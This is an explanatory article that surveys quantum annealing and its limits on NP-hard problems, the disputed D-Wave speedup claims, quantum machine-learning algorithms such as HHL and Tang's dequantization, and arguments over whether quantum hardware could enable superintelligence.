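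Jérémie Roland and Nicolas Cerf removed this problem in *Quantum Search by Local Adiabatic Evolution* by varying the speed of the anneal. The anneal has to slow to a speed of g² only over a stretch of length g, which takes a time of 1/g, or √N. The whole schedule takes about (π/2)√N. For 20 variables that is about 1,600 units of time, compared with about a million at constant speed. *Adiabatic Quantum Computing* (2016), a review by Tameem Albash and Daniel Lidar, includes a proof that no schedule can do better than order √N if it has to work for every possible marked item. Annealing therefore matches Grover's speedup on this search problem but cannot exceed it.

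Roland and Cerf could tune their schedule because they knew the gap in advance. In 2024 Braida and colleagues extended the method to a broad class of energy functions and again reached a running time of about 2^(n/2), but the schedule has to slow down where the gap is smallest. That point depends on how many assignments have each energy. For example, if every wrong assignment in a large search had energy 2 instead of 1, the point would move from s = 1/2 to about s = 1/3. Setting the schedule requires knowing the position to within about 2^(−n/2), and Braida and colleagues proved that predicting it even to within a fixed power of 1/n is NP-hard. Gate-based machines can reach the same speedup without this information.

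Even the full quadratic speedup would not be competitive with classical algorithms for independent sets. Choi (2025) points out in *Beyond Stoquasticity* that a simple classical algorithm from 1977 takes about 2^(n/3) steps for n points. For 100 points, that is about 10^10 steps, compared with 10^15 for a quantum search that ignores the links between points.

### Problems on which annealing provably fails

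Annealing could still do much better on problems with structure. In the first simulations, Farhi's team ran it on random inputs of up to 20 bits for Exact Cover, an NP-complete problem, and the running time seemed to grow polynomially. Aaronson reported in his 2005 survey that most computer scientists distrusted such small cases. Farhi would reply that if the times had looked exponential, nobody would have predicted that they would eventually become polynomial.

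The black-box bound on search assumes that each query returns only a yes or no, but counting the violated conditions of a 3-SAT formula reveals more. Van Dam and colleagues showed that the counts for all assignments with at most three variables set to true determine the count for every other assignment. With 100 variables, 166,751 queries therefore give enough information to determine which assignments satisfy the formula. Working out from those counts whether a satisfying assignment exists may still take exponential time, but it takes no more queries, so a lower bound on queries can't prove that annealing is slow.

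In one example, the energy of an n-bit string is the number of ones in it, except that the string of all ones has energy −1. Without the exception, the gap between the two lowest energy levels never falls below 0.707 at any length, and the anneal takes the same short time for a thousand bits as for ten. With the exception, most of the energy landscape still slopes down towards the string of all zeros, but the minimum is the string of all ones. While the system follows the slope, its amplitude on the string of all ones is at most 2^(−n/2), so the exception has almost no effect until the two levels cross. The gap at the crossing is at most of order n/2^(n/2), and the anneal needs a time of about 2^n/n². A classical algorithm that uses the fact that the energy depends only on the number of ones solves the problem in n + 1 steps.

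Van Dam and Vazirani later built 3-SAT formulas with the same kind of trap. But according to Aaronson's survey, Ben Reichardt constructed 3-SAT formulas that the adiabatic algorithm solves in polynomial time while simulated annealing takes exponential time. In these formulas, a narrow barrier blocks the path to the solution, and a quantum system can tunnel through it. Other classical methods may also solve them quickly.

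### The dispute over random problems

Specially built traps are weak evidence of how annealing performs on typical inputs. Altshuler, Krovi and Roland argued in *Anderson localization casts clouds over adiabatic quantum optimization* (2009) that annealing also fails on random Exact Cover problems. Each condition in Exact Cover requires exactly one of three given bits to be 1. At about 0.62 conditions per bit, the problems are close to the point where solutions run out, and the remaining solutions can differ in many bits.

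The argument starts with a problem that has two distant solutions, both with energy 0. Shortly before the end of the anneal, the remaining starting field shifts their energies by slightly different amounts, and the difference grows as √n for n bits. Adding a condition that the lower-energy solution violates makes that solution wrong but raises its energy by at most 4, so if n is large, it remains the lowest state until the field is almost gone. The system follows that state and then must change a large share of the bits at once to reach the correct solution.

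The gap at such a crossing is roughly the remaining field strength raised to the power of the number of bits that must change. In a simulated 200-bit case, the two solutions differed in 60 bits and crossed at a field strength of 0.51. Ignoring other factors, this gives a gap of about 10^(−18) and a required time of about 10^35. Altshuler and colleagues estimated that the gap shrinks faster than exponentially, which would make annealing slower than exhaustive search.

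Knysh and Smelyanskiy (2010), in *On the relevance of avoided crossings away from quantum critical point*, objected that random problems have far more than two solutions. The number grows as about e^(0.021n), from about 8 at 100 bits to about a billion at 1,000. The anneal follows the lowest of all these levels, and the differences among the lowest few do not grow with n. A crossing would therefore occur only at a strong field, where the approximation behind the argument may break down. Altshuler and colleagues ran numerical tests only up to 200 bits, too few to show the effect. Knysh and Smelyanskiy disputed only this explanation of why annealing fails and drew no conclusion about how fast it is.

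Dickson and Amin, who worked at D-Wave, replied that the failure depends on how one writes the energy function. For the independent-set problem, raising the penalty in proportion to the number of points removes the crossings with isolated local minima. Removing the crossings with clusters of minima that lie two bit changes apart requires different field strengths on different qubits. They showed that suitable strengths always exist, at least to second order in their approximation, but their general proof uses the solution itself to choose them.

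A more practical variant uses failed anneals to identify the local minima that trap the system, then weakens the field on the qubits involved. *Algorithmic approach to adiabatic quantum optimization* (2011) reports that a few such rounds removed the crossings in simulated 64-qubit problems, each with 100,000 to a million local minima. *Elimination of Perturbative Crossings in Adiabatic Quantum Optimization* (2011) describes a separate, simple way to write any Ising problem so that no such crossings occur between local minima and the best solution. The paper adds that this does not prove polynomial running time, because the gap could still be exponentially small for another reason.

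By then the news site Ars Technica had reported that quantum computers could not help with NP-complete problems at all. Aaronson replied in *Fighting Hype with Hype* that Altshuler and colleagues had studied one algorithm on one distribution of random inputs, with an argument at a "physics level of rigor". The Ars Technica article had also relied on adiabatic computing being universal. *Adiabatic Quantum Computation is Equivalent to Standard Quantum Computation* proves that adiabatic machines can do everything gate-based ones can, but in that proof the final state encodes the history of a whole computation, not the solution to an optimization problem. A limit on adiabatic optimization therefore does not necessarily apply to quantum computers in general.

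| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Annealing needs at least order 2^(n/2) time for unstructured search | Proved |
| Some problems have an exponentially small gap under the standard anneal | Proved |
| Random Exact Cover problems have gaps that shrink faster than exponentially | Argued from an approximation, disputed |
| Any Ising problem can be written so that crossings of this kind do not occur | Shown by a simple construction, which does not prove polynomial running time |
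| Every form of annealing takes more than polynomial time on some NP-hard inputs | Conjectured |

The last statement would follow if NP is not contained in BQP.

### D-Wave's demonstration of 2007 and the 3,600-fold figure

A D-Wave machine runs an anneal in microseconds, repeats it thousands of times, and keeps the best result. It operates slightly above absolute zero, and heat and stray fields can knock the system out of its lowest-energy state even when the anneal is slow. Judging its results therefore takes experiments as well as theory.

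In February 2007 D-Wave demonstrated a 16-qubit chip, Orion, at the Computer History Museum in California. The chip searched for molecules similar to a given one, worked out a seating plan and filled in a Sudoku. D-Wave presented no tests against classical computers. Sixteen binary variables have only 65,536 possible settings, so a program that checks a billion a second can try them all in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Aaronson and Vazirani wrote their letters about solving NP-complete problems "in one shot" in response to *The Economist*'s coverage of the demonstration.

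The first large speedup figure came from a 2013 test by Catherine McGeoch, a computer scientist who had consulted for D-Wave, and Cong Wang. They ran a D-Wave chip with 439 working qubits on random problems that matched the chip's wiring. The chip took about half a second to find solutions that took CPLEX, a commercial optimization program, about half an hour. This is the source of the claim that D-Wave's machine was 3,600 times faster than a classical computer. But CPLEX is a general-purpose program that also tries to prove that no better solution exists, which the chip does not do. The programmer Alex Selby soon wrote a classical solver for this wiring that outperformed the chip.

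The wiring makes these problems easier than one would expect from their number of variables. A full chip of that generation had 512 qubits in an 8 × 8 grid of cells, and only 32 qubits in each row of cells connected to the next row. A classical program can therefore work through the chip row by row, storing the best energy so far for each of the 2^32 (about 4 billion) settings of those 32 qubits, rather than checking all 2^512 assignments. For n qubits wired this way, the exponent grows as √(2n). A problem in which every variable interacts with every other does not fit the wiring directly, so several qubits have to represent each variable, and the 512-qubit chip had room for only about 33 variables.

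### The tests of 2014 and 2015

In 2014 Troels Rønnow, Matthias Troyer and colleagues published a more careful test in *Science*. They ran a D-Wave Two and simulated annealing on random problems with up to 503 qubits and compared how the running times grew with problem size. They found no evidence of a quantum speedup across the full set of problems, and inconclusive results for subsets.

They also identified a way such tests can mislead. The chip could not anneal in less than 20 microseconds, which was longer than the small problems needed. This inflated its times on small problems, so the chip seemed to scale better with problem size than it really did.

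In December 2015, Hartmut Neven's team at Google reported that a D-Wave 2X was about 10^8 times faster than simulated annealing on a single processor core for problems with 945 variables. Google had designed the problems to favor tunneling. They contain pairs of eight-qubit clusters, in which a strong field pulls one cluster towards the right value and a weaker field pulls the other towards the wrong one. To correct the second cluster, simulated annealing has to flip its qubits one at a time, and the energy rises before it falls. A quantum system can tunnel through this energy barrier and flip all eight qubits together.

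The annealer was also up to 10^8 times faster than quantum Monte Carlo, a classical method that imitates tunneling, but that advantage stayed a constant factor as the problems grew. Google's paper acknowledged that other classical algorithms could solve most problems on this wiring about as fast as the D-Wave 2X. For instance, a program can remove the barrier by treating each cluster as a single variable. The experiment is good evidence that tunneling in these chips can help a computation, but the factor of 10^8 compares the annealer with one classical method on inputs chosen because that method handles them badly.

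Kammerlander and colleagues state that, in general, better performance on selected inputs, or at a single problem size, does not establish an asymptotic speedup. This applies to both famous D-Wave figures.

### Physical simulation and approximate optimization

D-Wave's strongest recent claim is about physics. In March 2025, Andrew King and colleagues reported in *Science* that the company's newer annealers had run simulations of magnetic materials that were infeasible on classical computers. They changed the energy function within nanoseconds, deliberately too fast for the system to stay in its lowest state, and measured correlations between spins on several kinds of lattice. They estimated that the best classical method they tested would need close to a million years on the Frontier supercomputer to match the largest runs.

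Two groups using classical computers responded within days. Joseph Tindall, Miles Stoudenmire and colleagues reproduced results for two- and three-dimensional lattices on far smaller computers, using tensor networks, a compressed way of storing quantum states. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo simulated some of the three-dimensional lattices with a different method. King's team replied that neither group had covered every lattice and size in the experiment. The dispute over the hardest cases is about whether classical computers can simulate a quantum system, a task quantum computers should be good at. Even a clear quantum win would show nothing about NP-hard problems, because the experiment did not involve finding a best solution.

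Humberto Munoz-Bauza and Daniel Lidar tested quantum annealing on optimization problems in a 2025 paper in *Physical Review Letters*. They used a D-Wave Advantage with a form of error suppression that combines several qubits into one, which left more than 1,300 variables. The problems were Ising models on a two-dimensional network with finely graded random couplings. They compared the annealer with one of the best classical heuristics for such problems, a version of parallel tempering, which runs many copies of a search at different temperatures and lets them exchange states. The annealer's running time grew more slowly with problem size than the heuristic's when the goal was a solution within 1%, or a looser margin, of the lowest possible energy.

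This is better evidence than the earlier figures because it shows how running time grows and compares the annealer with a strong competitor. But the advantage was for approximate solutions, and approximating a two-dimensional model to within a fixed percentage is not NP-hard unless P equals NP. A classical computer can cut the network into square blocks, solve each block exactly and ignore the links between them. Larger blocks have a smaller share of their links on the boundary, so some fixed block size keeps the error below 1%. The running time then grows only in proportion to the number of variables, though solving blocks that large would be far too slow in practice. The annealer's lead over parallel tempering may therefore be useful, but it can't become an exponential lead over every classical algorithm.

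| Claim | What the annealer solved | Comparison | Evidence about NP-hard worst cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Wave, 2007 | Three small puzzles on 16 qubits | None | No |
| McGeoch and Wang, 2013 | Random problems on the chip's wiring, 439 qubits | CPLEX, 3,600 times slower | No |
| Rønnow and colleagues, 2014 | Random problems, up to 503 qubits | Simulated annealing, no speedup found | No |
| Google, 2015 | Problems designed for tunneling, 945 variables | Simulated annealing, 10^8 times slower | No |
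| King and colleagues, 2025 | Simulation of magnets | Tensor networks and other simulations, disputed | No, not optimization |
| Munoz-Bauza and Lidar, 2025 | Approximate solutions, over 1,300 variables | Parallel tempering, slower growth for the annealer | No |

### Choi's claim of an exponential speedup

In *Exponential Quantum Speedup on Structured Hard Instances of Maximum Independent Set*, Choi (January 2026) makes the much stronger claim that her annealing algorithm would find the largest independent set in polynomial time on a family of networks where both standard annealing and classical algorithms would need exponential time.

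The networks consist of cliques, groups in which every point is linked to every other, so an independent set can include at most one point from each. Several cliques with no links between them form a block, and every network has at least three blocks. Almost every point is linked to almost all the points in other blocks. Choosing one point from every clique in a single block therefore gives an independent set to which no other point can be added. Choi creates the largest independent set by picking a few points from each block and deleting all the links between them, then hides it by deleting other links so that the chosen points do not stand out by having fewer.

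In the smallest example, with 96 points, the hidden set has 10. One block has eight cliques of six points, which gives 6^8, or about 1.7 million, ways to choose a set of 8. A standard anneal is drawn towards these slightly smaller sets and has to cross an exponentially small gap to reach the hidden set.

Choi's algorithm uses that failure. A short anneal ends in one of the near-misses, and a classical program can identify all the cliques in the block from that one result. The next anneal adds a coupling between the points of each clique. This coupling raises the energy of states whose amplitudes within a clique have the same sign, and lowers the energy of states where they have opposite signs. Ordinary annealers such as D-Wave's keep every amplitude in the lowest state positive or zero, but the coupling allows negative amplitudes, so interference can cancel some outcomes.

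For a clique of nine points, with the starting field off and a coupling of 0.1, the same-sign energy rises from −1 to −0.8 and the opposite-sign energy falls to −1.025. For a block of 32 such cliques, the same-sign energy rises from −32 to −25.6, which should stop the near-misses from competing with the hidden set. If the coupling is too strong, the opposite-sign states drop so low in energy that they become a new trap. Choi derives four bounds on the coupling strength that should prevent this, and repeats the procedure for each block that causes a crossing.

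The polynomial-time claim rests on several unproved steps. Choi judges the running time by whether levels cross in a simplified model, instead of bounding the gap of the full system. The model treats one block and the hidden set at a time. Choi writes in her 2025 paper that this reduction is "not presented as a formal derivation", though calculations on small cases support it. Dickson and Amin's 2010 warning also applies, since the gap may be small elsewhere even after all the known crossings are gone.

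The classical side of the comparison is weaker still. Choi says that classical algorithms would need exponential time on these networks unless P = NP, but she does not prove that the family is NP-hard, which this claim requires. Choi is wrong to say in her 2025 paper that such a proof would settle P versus NP, because proving NP-hardness only takes a translation from a problem already known to be NP-hard. P ≠ NP also does not imply exponential time. The algorithms of October 2026 solve the general independent-set problem in subexponential time, but only on networks too large to exist.

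Her own tests do not show exponential growth either. She ran ReduMIS, a leading classical program for independent sets, and ran parallel tempering with a limit of 60 seconds per network.

| Points | Hidden set | Near-miss sizes in the three blocks | ReduMIS time | Best set from parallel tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 10 | 4, 8, 3 | 50 seconds | 8 |
| 300 | 22 | 16, 20, 9 | 414 seconds | 20 |
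| 436 | 30 | 24, 28, 13 | 798 seconds | 24 |
| 572 | 38 | 32, 36, 17 | 2,676 seconds | 36 |

ReduMIS found the hidden set every time on a laptop. Its running time grew 53-fold between 96 and 572 points, roughly in proportion to the number of points raised to the power 2.2. Four measurements are too few to distinguish polynomial from exponential growth, especially since the program reached its time limit on the largest network.

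The results from parallel tempering suggest that the first phase of Choi's algorithm doesn't need a quantum computer. Parallel tempering returned sets of exactly the same sizes as the near-misses, and one near-miss is enough to identify a block's cliques.

A classical program built for these networks might also find the hidden set. In the 572-point network, the 16 hidden points in the first block all lack links to the same 22 hidden points in the other two blocks. Each ordinary point in their cliques lacks about as many links, but to different points. If the procedure deletes those links at random, two ordinary points would share only about two missing links on average, so a program could search for the points that share all 22. Choi conjectures that no tailored classical algorithm solves the family efficiently, but ReduMIS and parallel tempering are general-purpose methods that do not search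 for this pattern.

Choi also proposes scaled-down versions that existing gate-based quantum computers could run. These replace each large clique with a single effective point. Running them could confirm that negative amplitudes remove the crossing. It would not show whether the full networks are hard for classical computers, but programmers could already test that on classical machines.

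## What quantum computers could add to machine learning

Quantum computers could strengthen AI without solving NP-hard problems by speeding up the calculations that machine learning uses. Many of these calculations are linear algebra. For example, fitting a straight line to data means solving a small system of linear equations. A quantum algorithm from 2008 could provide an exponential speedup for some very large systems.

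### The linear-systems algorithm

*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) presents an algorithm, usually called HHL, for systems of N linear equations in N unknowns. Such a system is written Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known vector and x is the solution. HHL stores the N entries of b as the amplitudes of about log N qubits. It then splits b into eigenvectors of A, which are vectors that A only stretches or shrinks, and divides each part by its eigenvalue, the factor by which A scales it. Together, the divided parts give x.

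Take these two equations:

0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1
0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0

The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. The vector b = (1, 0) splits into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1), which add up to the solution, (1.5, −0.5).

HHL finds the eigenvalues by phase estimation and then has to divide by them. No quantum gate can do this directly, because the squared amplitudes must still add up to 1, so HHL rotates an extra qubit to make its amplitude for 1 inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. In the example, that amplitude is 0.5 for the first part of b and 1 for the second. Measuring the extra qubit gives 1 with probability 5/8, and the remaining qubit then holds amplitudes proportional to 1.5 and −0.5. If the measurement gives 0, the run has failed and the computer starts again.

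Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, lists four conditions for an exponential speedup:

1. The computer can load b into its amplitudes quickly.
2. It can efficiently simulate a physical system whose energies are the eigenvalues of A. This is possible if, for example, each row of A has only a few nonzero entries that are easy to look up.
3. The matrix is well-conditioned, meaning that the ratio κ of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue is small. Otherwise the extra qubit rarely comes out as 1.
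4. The user needs only a summary of x, such as a weighted sum of its entries. Measuring the qubits in the example gives "first entry" nine times out of ten, which reveals neither 1.5 nor the minus sign of −0.5.

The condition on κ also keeps HHL from solving NP-hard problems. Harrow and colleagues show that if the running time grew only as a power of log κ, BQP would equal PSPACE and would therefore contain NP. They also show how to encode any quantum computation as a linear system, so if quantum computers give an exponential speedup on any problem, HHL gives one on some linear systems. But Aaronson calls the resulting systems extremely artificial.

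### What it costs to load a billion numbers

Suppose N is a billion, each row of A has 10 nonzero entries, κ is 10 and the allowed error is 1%. The table leaves out constant factors and uses Aaronson's estimate of HHL's running time, log N × κ × (entries per row) / error. The classical method is conjugate gradient, a standard way to solve such systems.

| Task | Steps |
|---|---|
| Classical computer, all billion entries of x | 1.5 × 10^11 |
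| HHL, data already in quantum memory, one measurement | 3 × 10^5 |
| HHL, loading b one number at a time, one measurement | 10^9 |
| HHL, loading b for every run, all billion entries of x | 10^18 |

Loading b makes the quantum computation about 3,000 times as long. The classical computation still takes 150 times as many steps, but slow quantum gates would more than cancel that advantage. Reading out the whole solution takes at least a billion runs, and each run must reload b because measurement destroys the state.

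Quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which the traveling salesman algorithms also need, would avoid the reloading, but Aaronson points out that it would have to be passive, with no separate processor for each stored number. Otherwise, those processors could solve the equations classically in about (log N)² steps. Some problems avoid loading because a formula generates the data, though text and photographs have no such formula. For example, one proposal applies HHL to the scattering of radio waves off smooth shapes, where the computer can calculate the entries of A and b as it needs them.

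### Tang's classical algorithms

Recommendation systems once looked like the best case for an exponential quantum speedup in machine learning. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm that recommends products from a table of users' ratings, and specified the data structure needed to load the ratings. Tang set out to prove that no classical algorithm could match it, but instead found one that was only polynomially slower, described in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018).

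Tang noticed that the same data structure lets a classical computer pick an entry of a vector with probability proportional to its square, as measuring the quantum state would do. Such samples are enough for a lot of linear algebra. To estimate the product of v = (3, 4) and w = (1, 2), which is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11, the computer picks the first entry with probability 9/25 or the second with probability 16/25. It then divides w's entry by v's and multiplies by 25, the sum of v's squares. The result is 8.33 or 12.5, and the average weighted by these probabilities is exactly 11. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy depends on the angle between the vectors, not on how many entries they have, so the method also works for vectors with a billion entries.

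The algorithm needs this sampling access, and the table of ratings must be close to a matrix of low rank, meaning that a few types of taste explain most of it. The algorithm's proven running time was impractical, since it grows as k^12/ε^12 for rank k and error ε, which is 10^24 for a rank of 10 and an error of 0.1. Researchers then found similar algorithms for other tasks, including low-rank linear systems and principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data. They have also lowered the exponents, but the method for regression in *An Improved Classical Singular Value Transformation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) still takes time proportional to κ^11. None of these algorithms removes HHL's speedup for sparse matrices of high rank.

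Quantum algorithms for linear algebra also keep a polynomial advantage over classical ones. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, measure the difficulty of a matrix by a number ρ, whose square is at most the rank. When κ and the error are fixed, quantum algorithms need about ρ queries and the best classical ones need about ρ^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the proof that this gap is essentially the largest possible and that some matrices reach it.

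A quartic speedup could in principle overcome slow quantum gates. But the comparison does not count the steps needed to fill the memory, and the hard matrices have about ρ^4 entries. For ρ = 1,000, filling the memory takes about 10^12 steps, after which the quantum computer makes roughly 1,000 queries. The classical algorithm makes up to about 10^12 queries, so the speedup is useful only if many calculations share the same data.

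### Barren plateaus

Another approach replaces the neural network with a quantum circuit whose gates have adjustable angles. A classical computer changes the angles step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the circuit performs. *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues, 2024) describes the main obstacle, called a barren plateau, in which the loss is almost flat nearly everywhere and its typical slope shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits.

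This happens, for example, in a very simple circuit that rotates each of 50 qubits by its own random angle, when the loss depends on the probability that all 50 read 0. Each qubit reads 0 with an average probability of 1/2, so the probability for all 50 averages 1/2^50, or about once in 10^15 runs. At a million runs a second, that is about once in 36 years. Until that outcome occurs, the measurements give no indication of which way to turn any angle. Larocca and colleagues describe training with too few measurements as a random walk.

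Measuring each qubit separately would remove this plateau, but a classical computer could then easily simulate the training, because the qubits never interact. Many other circuits without plateaus also seem easy to simulate classically. Deep circuits, a poor choice of loss and hardware noise can all produce plateaus. Steep regions around good solutions may still exist, but they take up an exponentially small share of the possible settings.

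### Learning from quantum experiments

The strongest proofs of a quantum advantage in learning are about data that start out as quantum states. A qubit has three basic properties, X, Y and Z, and measuring one disturbs the others. But a joint measurement on two identical copies can reveal the products XX, YY and ZZ together, and the averages of these products are the squares of the averages of X, Y and Z. Twenty qubits have about a trillion combinations of such properties, and measurements on pairs of copies provide information about all of them.

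*Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2021) proves that a quantum computer that stores copies of a quantum state and processes them jointly can need exponentially fewer experiments than measuring the copies one at a time. It also demonstrates a substantial advantage on up to 40 superconducting qubits with 1,300 gates. *Foundations for learning from noisy quantum experiments* (2022) proves that the exponential advantage can survive noise in the quantum device. But in one standard learning setting, *Advantage of Entangled Learning Rules in Quantum Measurement Class Learning* (2026) finds at most a polynomial advantage, under a natural constraint on the measurements.

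These results could help AI systems used to study molecules, materials or quantum sensors. They don't apply to a language model's training text, which anyone can copy and reread without changing it.

### Generative models

In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) trained a quantum model that produces strings of bits. A classical computer can learn the model's parameters from examples, which avoids barren plateaus, but generating new strings from a large enough model requires a quantum computer.

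The experiment used up to 68 qubits on a Google chip. Huang and colleagues chose the model's parameters, generated training data from them and recovered the parameters to a precision of 0.001. They gave the same data to transformers, the type of network behind language models, and to decision trees. As the problem grew, the quantum model matched the target distribution much better than either.

But the data came from the same family of quantum models, so the quantum learner had the right structure from the start. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that classical computers may be able to simulate even the largest of these runs. Their evidence for larger models comes from mapping an earlier 67-qubit experiment onto the new model, and they estimate that training at that size would take about a million examples. They say that finding practical data with a suitable distribution is still to be done.

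### Less memory for ordinary data

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves a quantum advantage on ordinary data, in memory rather than time. The method, quantum oracle sketching, processes each data point once and then discards it.

Suppose each data point pairs a number x from 1 to 1,000 with a label of 0 or 1. Whenever a pair with label 1 arrives, the computer rotates the amplitude of that x by a thousandth of a half-turn. After a million random pairs, each x has appeared about 1,000 times, so the rotations for each x with label 1 add up to about a half-turn, which reverses the sign of its amplitude. One query in Grover's algorithm produces the same sign flip.

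An algorithm that makes Q queries needs about N × Q² data points for N possible values of x. Grover's search makes about √N queries, so it would need about N² data points, and reading the whole list would be much faster. The method is useful only for algorithms that make very few queries. For certain kinds of classification, dimension reduction and linear systems, Zhao and colleagues prove that a quantum computer needs memory that grows only as a power of log N, while a classical computer that sees the same amount of data needs memory of nearly N. This difference in memory would remain even if P equaled BQP.

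Zhao and colleagues used simulations to estimate the memory savings for film reviews and for gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits replaced 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers, depending on the classical method. Even at the upper end, that is fewer than 60 million numbers, which fit in a phone's memory. Loading the data still takes about N steps, and they note that a classical computer with enough memory may well be faster. The advantage would matter for data streams too large to store, such as those from particle colliders.

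### Training and running large language models

No one has demonstrated a quantum speedup for training or running a large language model. The most direct proposal for training, by Junyu Liu and colleagues, is to write a series of training steps as one linear system and solve it with a version of the HHL algorithm. The training equations are nonlinear, so the method adds products of the network's parameters as extra unknowns.

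Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, calculated the full runtime of training an image-recognition network. They assumed 100 training steps, products of up to three parameters and a result with only 100 nonzero weights.

| What the comparison includes | Quantum computer wins from about | Time needed at that size |
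|---|---|---|
| Solving the linear system | 1,000 parameters | 10^9 seconds (32 years) |
| Also loading and readout | 10^6 parameters | 10^19 seconds |
| The whole process, against ordinary training | 10^21 parameters | Over 10^20 seconds |

These figures assume quantum gates that take 10 nanoseconds and a classical computer that performs only a billion operations a second. Real training hardware is far faster. Wolf and colleagues cite a 65-billion-parameter language model that took 21 days to train on 2,048 graphics chips. The figures are also based on an older version of the quantum solver, so a newer one might lower the quantum times. But the method still needs a classical computer to calculate one gradient, the slope of the loss for every parameter, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the network. Ordinary training calculates 100 gradients over the same 100 steps,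 so the quantum method can never be more than about 100 times faster.

*Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (Rattew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a quadratic speedup for running trained, shallow image networks without QRAM, and a quartic speedup with the weights in QRAM. With the inputs in QRAM too, the time for k layers grows as a power of log N, raised to the power k, where N is the number of values in the input. Even if that power of log N were just log N, 10 layers would take about 4 × 10^10 steps for an image of 3,072 numbers, while ten ordinary layers that connect every input to every output need about 10^8 multiplications.

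Two experiments on existing models did not establish a speedup either. *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports training times of 3.2 to 7.8 hours with quantum layers and 6.6 hours without, but the quantum runs were set to stop sooner once training stopped improving. *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (2026) ran small circuits as the last layer of a language model on a trapped-ion machine, and measured energy use rather than speed.

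In the largest test so far, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (*Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, 2026) replaced eight of the 48 blocks in a 30-billion-parameter language model with a module built around 32 circuits of eight qubits each. After training by classical simulation, the model predicted text about as well as before. In almost every comparison, a classical network with the same number of parameters did slightly better than the module. In a separate test on a single block, turning off the entanglement or freezing the circuits at random angles improved the results, so any benefit from the module did not depend on entangling or training the circuits.

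Amoussou and colleagues then ran the circuits on a 156-qubit IBM processor. Each token took three jobs, each lasting about a minute and a half. They estimate that one standard test of text prediction would take around a million jobs, or nearly three years.

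## Would quantum hardware unlock superintelligence?

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every domain that matters. The lesser goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or strong AI, is a machine with roughly the mental abilities of a person. Nobody has yet trained a large language model faster with quantum hardware, but executives and physicists have predicted for years that quantum computers will help produce AGI or something beyond it.

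### What people have claimed

In May 2020 Peter Chapman, then chief executive of the quantum computing company IonQ, said that "it's likely Strong AI isn't classical, it's quantum mechanical as well". The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* (2020) reports two of his reasons. He argued that the brain is an electrochemical machine whose chemistry classical computers will not be able to simulate even in a million years. He also pointed out that machine learning is largely optimization, which he expected quantum computers to do better, partly because they "work on the problem in parallel".

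The physicist Michio Kaku told Big Think that quantum computers are "the wildcard" that could change the whole landscape of AI. In August 2023 an article in the South China Morning Post predicted that they would "exponentially increase processing speed". Slashdot's *Will Quantum Computing Supercharge AI* reports that the article also quoted Kaku and suggested that quantum computers may provide the power "to finally create an intelligent machine", though that phrase may be the newspaper's rather than Kaku's. Scott Aaronson's *Book Review*, published a few months before the article, covers Kaku's book on quantum computing and includes the advice "DO NOT BUY" in its title.

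*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), by Caltech particle physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, is the most careful recent case for quantum computing in AI. They argue that classical AI struggles with hard optimization problems because the best solution is very rare among the possible ones. A quantum computer, they say, can reach solutions of the same quality in quadratically fewer steps for many types of problem, and sometimes in exponentially fewer. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by its hundredth birthday, in the 2050s. They do not claim that quantum computers solve NP-hard problems efficiently, nor do they promise superintelligence.

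Other recent claims are milder than their headlines. In The Korea Daily's *IonQ CEO says quantum computing will reshape AI and national security* (2026), IonQ's current chief executive, Niccolo de Masi, expects graphics chips and quantum algorithms to work together. In podcast host John Koetsier's *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?* (2026), the guest, a quantum software executive, mostly describes AI agents speeding up quantum research.

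### Two arguments with the same first premise

None of these people spells out the popular argument in full, but it goes like this:

1. NP-hard problems stand between today's AI and superintelligence.
2. Quantum computers solve NP-hard problems efficiently.
3. Quantum hardware would therefore remove the barrier.

Some sceptics argue for the opposite conclusion:

1. A superintelligence would have to solve NP-hard problems efficiently.
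2. No machine can do that.
3. Superintelligence is therefore impossible.

This second argument is rarer. The online forum post *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* mentions a half-joking tweet that asked where to find the sophisticated critics who claimed that AI is NP-complete. Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a serious version of the argument in a 2024 paper.

Nobody has proved the second premise of either argument. Both arguments also have the premise that superintelligence depends on solving NP-hard problems efficiently. If that premise is false, both arguments fail, whatever quantum computers can do.

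An efficient and practical method for solving NP-hard problems would make an AI system far more powerful, giving it extraordinary abilities in tasks with checkable answers. But the two arguments work only if superintelligence requires such a method, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Bostrom's definition only requires a machine to be much better than people, and no one has shown that human brains solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

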